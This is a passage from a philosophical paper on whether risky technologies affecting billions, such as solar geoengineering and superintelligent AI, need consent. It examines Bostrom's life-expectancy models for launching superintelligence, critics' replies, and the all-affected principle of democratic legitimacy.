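Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when a policymaker may treat a divided group as if it had consented. His examples are public health measures that restrict people's choices, such as a ban on gambling. The simplest rule would require a large enough fraction of the group to agree, but that fraction could include people who hardly ever gamble and support the ban only for the good of those who do. Grill thinks the number of such supporters makes no difference, because the gamblers still haven't agreed. The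 same reasoning applies to a risky technology if many of the people who approve of it would be safe from its dangers.

The fraction of people in favour also doesn't measure how much each person stands to lose. Grill imagines two groups of warriors, each with 81% in favour of a change and 19% against. In Sparta, the change is a ban on loitering in the courtyard. The majority merely like the spirit of the ban, while the minority can endure their training only because they spend the afternoons there together. In Athens, the change is a new courtyard. The majority desperately want it as a place to talk, while the minority dislike the idea but would lose almost nothing. Grill concludes that it may be reasonable to treat the Athenians as having consented, but not the Spartans.

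So a rule for group consent has to depend on costs and benefits. Grill shows that if it depends only on everyone's net gains and losses, it becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Consent then has no independent role, and someone who refused a risk has no complaint beyond the expected harm to her. Keeping the fraction of people who approve as part of the rule avoids this, but approval by 81% leaves 19 dissenters in a group of 100 and about 1.5 billion in the world. Grill's fraction-based rules treat the two cases alike, even though many more people in the second would bear a risk they had refused.

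### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is the clearest case of a technology that nobody could opt out of. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for governing geoengineering, say that researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* distinguishes three things consent could mean here.

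Explicit consent requires people to actually agree, which seems practically impossible for a global project and is impossible for future generations. Wong also asks how anyone could be properly informed when scientists are deeply uncertain, and how agreement could be voluntary when no one can opt out.

Implied consent is inferred from how people behave in a similar situation. For example, if people willingly accept the risk of driving, an official might conclude that they also accept a power station that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this inference requires an objective measure on which the two risks are similar, whereas the probabilities in geoengineering are unknown. It also assumes that people apply the same values in different areas of life and don't change them over time. And it lets experts decide for everyone else by claiming to know what people have already accepted.

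Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and chose by a fair procedure. It is the easiest kind of consent to apply to billions of people because nobody has to ask them, but they haven't actually agreed. Wong suggests that if the fairness of the procedure is what justifies the decision, one could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. People with different religions and ideas of a good life may also disagree about which conditions are fair.

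As the number of people affected grows, getting everyone's explicit consent becomes impossible, but claiming their implied or hypothetical consent gets no harder. That is a reason to distrust these substitutes, since a developer who can claim consent from eight billion people as easily as from one probably hasn't asked any of them.

Wong thinks many writers on geoengineering insist on explicit consent because they take participatory democracy for granted. Under that ideal, a decision is legitimate to the extent that the people subject to it take part in deliberation and agree. Someone who prefers representative democracy might require only that people would consent to the institutions that decide. Critics who call solar geoengineering undemocratic because individuals can't directly control it are therefore relying on one disputed model of democracy. In *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*,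 Horton, Reynolds and colleagues also reject the view that the technology is inherently incompatible with democracy, partly because they think non-deliberative forms of democracy can also be a standard for governing it.

Wong's argument is about legitimacy, and he largely sets aside the separate question of whether it is morally justified to put a particular person at risk. A man who wakes to find that his friend has been playing Russian roulette on him can object without appealing to a theory of democracy. Wong gives good reason to doubt that every legitimate decision requires everyone's explicit consent, but a person in serious danger may still have had a right to refuse.

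Wong also describes a "contextual approach", which chooses the kind of consent to suit the technology and the political beliefs of the people whose consent is needed. Under this approach, one reason to prefer something other than explicit consent is that a very large population is difficult to ask. This creates a bad incentive, because a scientist planning a trial over one valley might have to ask the residents, while a government planning to change the whole atmosphere would not. To prevent this, a project that affects too many people to ask should have to meet some other demanding requirement.

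### Does using a product imply consent?

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Some people claim that popularity on this scale shows that the public consents to what AI companies are doing. This is an argument from implied consent, and it faces most of Wong's objections.

Many users know little about the technology's drawbacks and dangers. Others use it because they fear falling behind at work, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would prefer a world without it. Even if someone who uses a chatbot to write a shopping list accepts the ordinary risks of using it, they haven't agreed that its maker should build a system more capable than any human.

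The comparison with risks that people already accept doesn't help justify imposing AI without consent either. If Häggström is right that the risk of extinction from AI is above 10%, no familiar product that the public willingly uses carries a similar risk. If the risk is one in a billion, the comparison is easier to make, but then the justification is mostly that the risk is small.

Even a user who understood and accepted all the dangers could consent only for herself. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were a little over 1% of the world's population. If a model endangered everyone, the other 99% would bear the risk without having used it. With a billion users, more people might have consented, but they still couldn't accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

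### Bystanders and research subjects

In studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, the infection may spread to people outside the study. Steel notes that American rules require consent from the volunteers but not from bystanders, and set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that both groups matter equally. A commissioned report on proposed Zika studies was stricter, holding that the risk to bystanders must be close to zero because they generally can't know about it or consent to it.

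A possible justification for treating bystanders differently is that researchers use their subjects as a means but don't use bystanders. The study needs people to infect, but it could go ahead if the neighbours all moved away. On this view, researchers may wrong a bystander if they expose her to an unreasonable risk, but they need her permission less often than they would need a subject's for a similar risk.

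This gives bystanders a weaker veto even when there is only one of them, so the difference doesn't depend on *N*. The distinction between subjects and bystanders does affect which technologies require consent, though. The Manhattan Project's physicists didn't need the world's population to test their bomb, so almost everyone alive was a bystander. In Chandler, the purpose of testing on public streets was to see how the cars behaved around real traffic and pedestrians, so the boy who was nearly hit was to that extent a subject of the experiment.

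Van de Poel thinks introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it amounts to a social experiment. If so, companies can't always claim that the people their products endanger are just bystanders. For example, a developer who releases a model partly to learn how it affects the public is using the public as test subjects.

The distinction also suggests, awkwardly, that a car company has more need to ask a pedestrian about a small risk of injury than the physicists had to ask anyone about a risk of ending the world. It may explain why using people requires special permission, but it doesn't show that people may be put in grave danger as long as nobody uses them.

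### Overriding a refusal

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, offer a different reason for going ahead without consent. They argue that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if those who refuse are primary contributors to the emissions that made the intervention necessary. They are replying to critics who say it must not proceed without the consent of states and their citizens.

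A factory owner who poisons a river has little standing to veto a clean-up on the grounds that the work would be noisy. His refusal would leave other people to suffer harm that he caused, much as a patient's refusal can lose its force when it puts others in serious danger.

But the argument depends on responsibility, not on the number of people exposed. It would apply even to two neighbours on a river, and it gives no reason to override the refusal of a country that has emitted very little. It is also harder to apply to citizens than to states, because a child born last year in a high-emitting country has contributed almost nothing to climate change but would still be exposed to the intervention.

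Even if the largest emitters have no standing to object, their losing a veto doesn't give anyone else the right to act. Who may decide, and how, is still an open question. A rich country that has emitted a great deal could hardly use the argument to justify acting alone over the objections of poorer countries.

### What a person who refuses is still owed

When a technology affects many people, giving each of them a veto is unworkable, but those who would have used it may still have a complaint. Steel thinks that a community, unlike each of its members, can reasonably claim the right to permit or forbid risky activities. He argues that researchers in a democratic state normally have the community's permission if they follow the law. Häggström likewise does not demand each person's consent to AI development, but he does demand "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would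 require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

The duty to seek collective authorisation is a plausible replacement for the duty to ask each person, but it protects dissenters less. A patient can refuse surgery, whereas an outvoted citizen has to live with the result. Van de Poel therefore adds other conditions to democratic approval. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over how the experiment is run, and be able to withdraw. He also wants vulnerable people left out or given extra protection, hazards and benefits distributed fairly, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm compensated.

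Some of these protections become harder to provide as a technology reaches more people. Nobody can withdraw from a change to the atmosphere, or be compensated after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

A developer could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, paying everyone in the world would cost $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk of death and $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output, for a 1% risk. *N* has a direct effect here, because a developer with a fixed profit could afford to compensate a small town but not a continent. Even full payment would not amount to consent, because some people wouldn't take the risk at that price.

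No world government exists to give permission for everyone, so it matters what a decision-maker may do when permission is unavailable. Steel considers a local version of this problem, in which researchers want to work with a community that its own government doesn't represent. He compares the community to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors treat such a patient without consent if delay would harm her and almost anyone would want the treatment, but they wait if she will soon wake up and the choice depends heavily on her values. Steel would allow research on reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool, because hardly anyone thinks people ought to suffer from heat. He would be much more reluctant if researchers were unsure whether a fair democratic process would approve the work.

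If extended to the whole world, Steel's test would permit some emergency measures that nobody has authorised, such as deflecting an asteroid. The test would be much harder to meet for solar geoengineering or a race to build superhuman AI, because people disagree deeply about whether they want either. Urgency might sometimes justify going ahead anyway, but whoever did so would owe an explanation to everyone they put in serious danger without a chance to refuse.

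## When the risk is said to be in everyone's interest

The strongest explanation that those imposing a technology could give is that everyone was already in danger and the technology improved each person's chances. Bostrom makes this case for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation, and thinks this is a better comparison than the one critics have made to playing Russian roulette with all of humanity. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and she can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health.

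In the comparison, humanity's disease is ageing, along with everything else that kills people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age of people now alive. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises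 life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of universal death, a person could expect 140 more years, over three times what she has now.

The highest risk worth taking depends on how large the benefit would be. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, that risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

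The number of people exposed, *N*, is not in the formula, because the benefit and the danger grow together. So a doctor with one patient and a company that endangers eight billion people face the same 97% limit. On the ex ante view, which judges complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known, nobody whose prospects improve has a complaint. Häggström's point that a release puts eight billion lives at stake has little force against this argument, because the same eight billion people would share the cure.

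Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support "any particular policy prescriptions". He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. That is a large omission, because a failed launch, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would leave no one behind.

### Choosing when to operate

A heart patient might postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom's timing models add this choice. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *x*₀ the chance of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

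*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*x*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% each year. At first, a year's wait lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has dropped to 32%.

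If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice would be to launch at once, with the risk still at 50%, because waiting would achieve too little. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait about four years, until the risk fell to roughly 3%. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait. If people discount future years at 3%, the nine-year wait becomes fifteen years.

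Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. In his more elaborate models, it is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests would let developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, though this helps only if they are willing to act on the results.

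None of these refinements makes the calculation depend on *N*, but they weaken the case for haste. The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it can't justify launching today if waiting two years would make the technology much safer.

### Does waiting put people at risk?

The surgery comparison implies that inaction is dangerous too. Bostrom's daily figure amounts to about 62 million deaths a year. But a year's delay causes that many deaths only if an earlier launch would have prevented them. If the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths caused by the delay is half as large.

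A company probably does not impose a risk by declining to build something, since everyone's chance of dying stays the same. A government that bans all companies from building superintelligence is in a different position, because it stops other people from supplying a possible treatment. If the treatment is as promising as Bostrom supposes, the government owes a justification to the people who would have benefited. The argument from inaction is therefore stronger against a ban than in favour of any particular company's launch.

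Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. It might drive research underground or into the military, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban. A leading developer that paused on its own, using its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, would avoid many of these dangers, but its pause would end when a competitor caught up.

A patient considering surgery would also ask about other treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine could make a long delay worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait fifty years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit from a much safer launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it is hard to know whether humanity is like a patient whose only hope is surgery or one who still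 has other treatments to try.

### Whose operation is it?

Suppose a patient has 40 years left to live, and a surgeon offers her an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her but would otherwise give her 1,400 years. Her life expectancy would rise to 1,260 years, but she refuses. If he drugs her and operates anyway, he wrongs her, even if his arithmetic is right and she survives. Doing the same to eight billion other people wouldn't change that.

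A defender of launching superintelligence could reply that, unlike a patient who turns down surgery, someone who blocks the launch also blocks it for other people, including the dying. That may be a good reason to override her. But it justifies the risk to her by what others gain rather than by her own interest, so the defender would need to show that their claims are stronger than hers.

People's interests also conflict over timing. Bostrom grants that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The table uses his formula to show how far apart their preferred launch dates can be, assuming, as before, that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

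| Years left without superintelligence | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7% | about 15 years | 23% |
| 40 | 97.1% | about 9 years | 32% |
| 20 | 98.6% | about 6 months | 49% |
| 5 | 99.6% | none | 50% |

All four people would rather launch today than never. But they must share one launch date, and launching today would expose the first person to more than twice the risk she would face on her own best date. The table probably understates the conflict because it uses a constant death rate, which gives someone with 60 years left a 15% chance of dying in the next decade. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces less than 1%, so she can wait longer with less risk of dying first.

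Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date, partly because poor people tend to have fewer years left. This concern is reasonable, but acting on it would expose the young to a greater risk for the sake of others. The problem wouldn't arise with a single patient, so *N* can matter here even though everyone faces the same *x*.

Attitudes to risk differ as well. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To allow for this, he counts additional years for somewhat less than earlier ones, and finds that the best wait becomes longer but his main results still hold. A stronger aversion to risk would have a larger effect. Someone who thinks seventy years make a full life would gain little from living to 1,430 unless the extra years were much better, and might refuse even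 a small risk. Bostrom rejects this attitude as a basic principle, arguing that people find extreme old age unappealing because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

Economists' models are also sensitive to attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner examine a case in which the risk of extinction rises as AI makes people richer. Their planner would consider the gamble only when the coefficient of risk aversion is around one or lower. The gamble offers more consumption rather than centuries of life, so the result doesn't refute Bostrom's, but it shows how much can depend on a preference that varies among reasonable people.

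People are also unreliable judges of what someone else would give up. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf consistently underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, but it is also a reason to doubt that those who would risk other people's lives for their benefit know what risks they would accept.

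### What the patients want

In his reply to the paper, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

He also doubts that people want what the model maximises. Häggström expects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, she wouldn't say even 1%, and would probably find the question absurd. An advocate of a rapid launch could say that she misunderstands her own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose every kind, but he rejects one that would take a 95% risk of killing everyone for the chance to give them longer lives.

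Many people care about more than how long they and their contemporaries live. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake, but points out that the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for her grandmother's sake. He suspects that such concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true among living people, but concern for people not yet born can't be cancelled out this way, because they have no preferences yet.

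Even a modest concern for the future could change the advice a great deal. In the example with a 50% starting risk, launching after nine years gives the average person a life expectancy of about 774 years. If people accepted a tenth less, or nearly 700 years, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 32% to 16%.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that this conclusion follows from a narrow set of assumptions. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse its focus on existing people as his overall view. He sees that focus as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks the part is worth examining separately. He also conceded that people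 may well quote the paper without its qualifications.

He also answered the objection that the analysis leaves the patient out. The patient presumably makes the final decision about her surgery, he said, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. Similarly, one can study how a launch would affect various people's interests without settling who ought to decide. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are less than ideally legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge it.

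This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer permission to act on the result. Surgery and Russian roulette differ in what the person at risk stands to gain, but either could be imposed on her without her consent.

### Killing everyone or killing most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also be the expected fraction of the population that superintelligence kills. Some readers find that this makes the argument much harder to accept. Suppose one launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone, while another is certain to kill 97% of people at random, leaving 240 million alive. If survivors of either launch live another 1,400 years, each person has a 3% chance of survival and an expectancy of 42 more years in both cases, slightly above the original 40. Most people would call the second launch an atrocity. But anyone who cares even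 a little about humanity's future has reason to think the first is worse, because it would probably end humanity.

Bostrom replied online that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, though the paper itself labels these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". He suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that the lottery would produce extremely unequal lifespans, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

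The reply about inequality points to a real difference between the two launches. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is less helpful to a developer, who would be launching the system rather than standing aside. Neither reply explains why a 97% chance of extinction would be worth two extra years of life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't say it would be.

The comparison is harder to judge when the risk is lower. A 10% chance that everyone dies corresponds to a launch that is certain to kill 800 million people. Everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be 1,260 years. Someone who approves of Frick's riskier vaccine, which lets one child in a thousand die so that the rest can be healthy, can't reject this launch merely because it is sure to have victims. They could still object to the number of deaths, the lack of consent or the fact that the system itself would kill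 people.

A 97% chance of killing everyone differs from the certainty of killing 97% of people only when many people are exposed. With one patient, both are an operation with a 97% chance of killing her. A formula that tracks only one person's prospects therefore gives the same result for both.

### Hansson's fair system

Imposing risks on people may be justifiable without adding up everyone's gains or asking for everyone's consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from each person's right not to have others endanger her health or property. He thinks others may sometimes override this right, because social life would be impossible if it were absolute, and he looks for a rule to determine when they may do so.

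One proposed principle permits a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh its total harms. That would let a factory endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Hansson also resists deciding by totals when they favour the larger group. In one of his examples, a chemical plant has a gas leak. Either a repairman goes in, with a 90% chance of dying, or the plant vents the gas and exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Venting would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might still choose it to avoid sacrificing one man.

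The opposite rule permits a risk only if the exposed person gains more from it than she stands to lose. This would ban traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. The pedestrian puts up with other people's driving and they put up with hers. The risks exchanged can also differ. She may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while someone in another town lives near a factory that makes something she uses.

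A social system for risk-taking could benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives safely while the other does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

If Bostrom's figures are right, superintelligence would satisfy even the strict rule that bans traffic, at least in expectation, because each person would gain more than she risks. It is less clear whether it would be fair. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch extends everyone's life. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that those who launch it might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves these matters aside.

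How much risk a person should accept depends on her chance of receiving the new medicine. If she has a one-in-ten chance and wants to maximise her life expectancy, she should accept a risk of up to 77%. If she knows she won't receive it, she can expect another 40 years of life if the launch succeeds and none if it fails, so any risk makes her worse off unless the launch helps her in some other way.

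Fairness can also count in favor of the launch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an equitable system might have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A sick person could appeal to this if healthy people wanted to delay a cure for decades. But she would be asking for a fair share of medical progress, and it doesn't follow that she may have it however great the risk to them.

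The reciprocity that makes driving acceptable is also mostly missing. Drivers endanger one another, but a few developers would endanger billions of people who pose no comparable risk to them. Hansson's rule allows uneven exchanges within a larger system, so a launch could still be acceptable, but the developers must point to something else that makes the arrangement fair, such as a guarantee that everyone will get the medicine.

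Hansson wants a justification for exposing each particular person to the risk, rather than for accepting the risk in the abstract. This standard doesn't change with the number of people, but it is harder to meet for eight billion than for one, because every one of them must get a fair share. A company might be able to guarantee treatment to everyone in a small town. To guarantee it to the whole world, it would need governments and health services it doesn't control to commit to cooperating before the launch, while people could still object to the terms.

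## Who is entitled to a say

A person may object to being put at risk even on good terms, because she had no part in setting them. Critics of new technologies argue more generally that people affected by a decision are entitled to a say in it. When one company or government decides alone, most of them have no say, so the critics conclude that the decision is illegitimate even if the risk is worth taking.

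*King for a Day?* (2016), a Stanford Law School blog post, applies the argument to gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population as its members breed. A gene drive might one day eliminate the world's mosquitoes. The writer would almost certainly vote for that, and rejects the complaint that scientists who do such things are "playing God". But the writer objects that they are "playing king" by changing the world without sharing the decision with the people who will live with the results.

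Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) makes the same charge against AI companies. It cites Sam Altman's 2016 statement that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, which never happened. The article predicts that the public would vote to stop AI development. Its evidence is mostly American surveys, and people can be more worried than excited about a technology without wanting to ban it. But the complaint that the public wasn't consulted doesn't depend on how people would have voted.

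### When being affected matters

The first premise is known as the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all alike must be approved by all. They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun to cool the planet. Some regions benefit, others get worse storms, and one country sends soldiers. Even if every American approved, people in the harmed regions would have had no say.

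The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave counterexamples to the idea that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, when the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, the musicians in his orchestra stood to lose well-paid work, but they had no right to vote on whether he did. Nozick argued that some decisions belong to the person who makes them, however much they affect others. Other acts, such as cutting off someone's arm, are already forbidden because they violate people's rights. He doubted that enough decisions fell outside these two groups to support a general right to a say.

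Four million suitors would have no more right to a vote than four. If nobody has a claim against a certain kind of effect, increasing the number of people who suffer it doesn't create one.

Imposing a risk of death on someone is different from rejecting his marriage proposal, but Nozick's theory doesn't handle risk well. Killing someone violates her rights, but Nozick admitted that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to say how high a chance of killing her must be to violate them too. If any chance counts, nobody may drive, but if only large chances count, a developer may impose a one-in-a-million risk on everyone alive without asking anyone. Somebody has to set the threshold, and it is hard to see why the people imposing the risk should set it alone. The premise is therefore more plausible if it gives people a say only in decisions that seriously endanger their lives or other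 vital interests, even when just one person is endangered.

### Almost everyone, almost everywhere

It is also unclear who counts as affected. Suppose a government votes on whether to cool the planet. A yes vote would change the climate for everyone, while a no vote would leave the climate abroad as it was. So if only those actually affected may vote, nobody knows who was entitled to take part until the result is in. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But because voters also decide what goes on the agenda, and almost anything could go on it, the principle would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepted this as the ideal but, since it is unworkable, suggested that international law could instead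 require compensation for outsiders whose interests a decision harms.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to identify the group that should make each decision. This problem is serious for ordinary politics but less so for a technology that might kill everyone, because the risk to everyone's life is a good reason to include the whole world.

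Setting a minimum level of risk would keep the principle from applying to everything else. Someone who has a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying because of a neighbour's barbecue is possibly affected but doesn't need a vote. As with permission, exposing more people to the same chance wouldn't change that.

Whoever defines a danger also influences the decision before anyone votes. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the most widely used definitions of existential risk, which come from Bostrom. Under his definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Someone who accepts this definition will think that permanently abandoning a powerful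 technology could be as catastrophic as a fatal accident with it. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people share this view, and call it undemocratic to tie the study of dangers to all of humanity to the beliefs of a powerful minority.

### Affected by a decision or subject to it

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a government can coerce. It explains why citizens may vote on laws even though a woman's suitors get no vote on whom she marries, since she isn't ordering the men she turns down to do anything. But it leaves out many people whom a decision harms. A national fishing quota binds only the country's own fishermen, though it also affects foreigners who fish the same stock.

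The same gap appears when a national project endangers people abroad. An AI company cannot tax or arrest them, and an accident could kill them even if they had never been subject to the laws of the country where it began. Under this principle, the same people are entitled to a say whether the project endangers ten foreigners or seven billion.

A defender of the all-subjected principle could reply that permitting a project also involves coercion. If protesters broke into the laboratory to stop a release, the police would arrest them. The law therefore forces people to put up with the risk, and the state would also use it against foreigners who tried to intervene, like the soldiers in the novel. But this reply extends the vote to almost everyone the project endangers, which is what the all-affected principle does. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties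 even in the best account of what it means to be subject to the law, and conclude that the all-affected principle must supplement it. This seems right for risky technologies, because a foreigner's complaint is that someone has endangered her, and that complaint would be just as serious if nobody had given her any orders.

### Ten people and ten million

People who are entitled to a say may not be entitled to an equal one. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, which is similar to Varelius's proposal for collective consent. They define a person's stake as how much the decision affects her chance to live a flourishing life, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle her to extra votes. They think equal votes are appropriate in national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

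Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the appeal of weighting votes by stakes with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses what she cares about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass.

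The number of people affected can decide a vote even when votes are weighted by how much each person's risk would change. Suppose a new medicine factory would expose ten nearby residents to a 10% risk of death, while the medicine would reduce the risk of death for ten million other people by one in a million each. If everyone has an equal vote, the residents hold about a millionth of the votes. If votes are weighted, each resident's vote counts 100,000 times as much as anyone else's, but the residents still lose by ten to one. The weighted vote would be tied if only a million people stood to benefit.

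Proportional power therefore protects a few people with much at stake only until the other side is large enough. A theorem by Brighouse and Fleurbaey explains why. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, and each vote is weighted by what the voter would gain or lose, the votes on each side add up to the total at stake on that side, so the option with the larger total wins. The weights can give extra priority to the worst-off, but enough small gains can outweigh any finite priority.

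The scheme adds up people's interests through a vote, so the objections to adding up small benefits also apply to it. Each resident has a stronger claim to be heard than any beneficiary, but that doesn't settle which side should win.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Someone endangered by ten projects might then have a tenth of a vote on each, while someone endangered by only one would have a whole vote. Angell and Huseby reject this and weight votes separately for each decision. One objection to their view is that rich investors would gain extra power because they have more money at stake. They reply that a sum of money doesn't measure how much someone's interests matter, and that a few poor people who would lose a place essential to their way of life could outweigh a billionaire.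 They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

### What a larger number changes

If even one seriously endangered person can have a claim to a say, the claim doesn't arise from the number of people involved, though that number does affect how a decision-maker can satisfy it.

A developer who endangers one neighbour can talk to her and try to reach an agreement. One negotiator who spent a minute with each person would need about 15,000 years to speak to eight billion people, and would almost certainly meet some who refused. With so many people, some public institution has to replace private bargaining. Some writers on geoengineering have made the same shift. Wong reports that David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2009 that geoengineering research should require informed consent. By 2013 they had decided that consent as doctors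 and medical researchers understand it did not suit geoengineering, and they required political legitimacy instead.

A larger electorate also gives each person less control. One measure of that control is the chance that a single vote decides the result. If *N* other people vote by tossing coins, the chance that they tie and one more voter decides is about √(2/(π*N*)). That is 1 in 1,250 with a million others and about 1 in 110,000 with eight billion. If each of them is even 51% likely to favor the same option, the chance is practically zero.

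Dilution matters less when voters have the same interests. If everyone faces the same danger for the same benefit, a person loses little by having a tiny share of the vote, because the others have the same reasons as she does to vote for or against the technology. When only a few people are in danger, like the residents near the factory, they can't count on other voters to share their reasons.

Finally, the people at risk can outnumber every existing electorate. Town councils and national parliaments can decide about dangers to their own town or country, but there is no elected body to decide about a danger to the world. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that territory is no longer a good guide to who affects whom. He also explains why existing voters resist sharing power. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper predicted that the middle classes, once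 they had the vote, would help working people to win it. Instead, the middle classes began to defend the institutions they had attacked. Americans would have a similar reason to oppose a world vote on an American AI model, since they make up only about 4% of the world's population.

### When a private matter becomes public

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the number of people affected a more direct role. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that a conversation is private if it mainly affects the people having it. If it affects the welfare of many others, it becomes a public matter, whether the speakers are a king and his chief minister or merchants planning to corner a market. By this test, a conversation between two executives about releasing a dangerous model is a public matter, even though they own the company.

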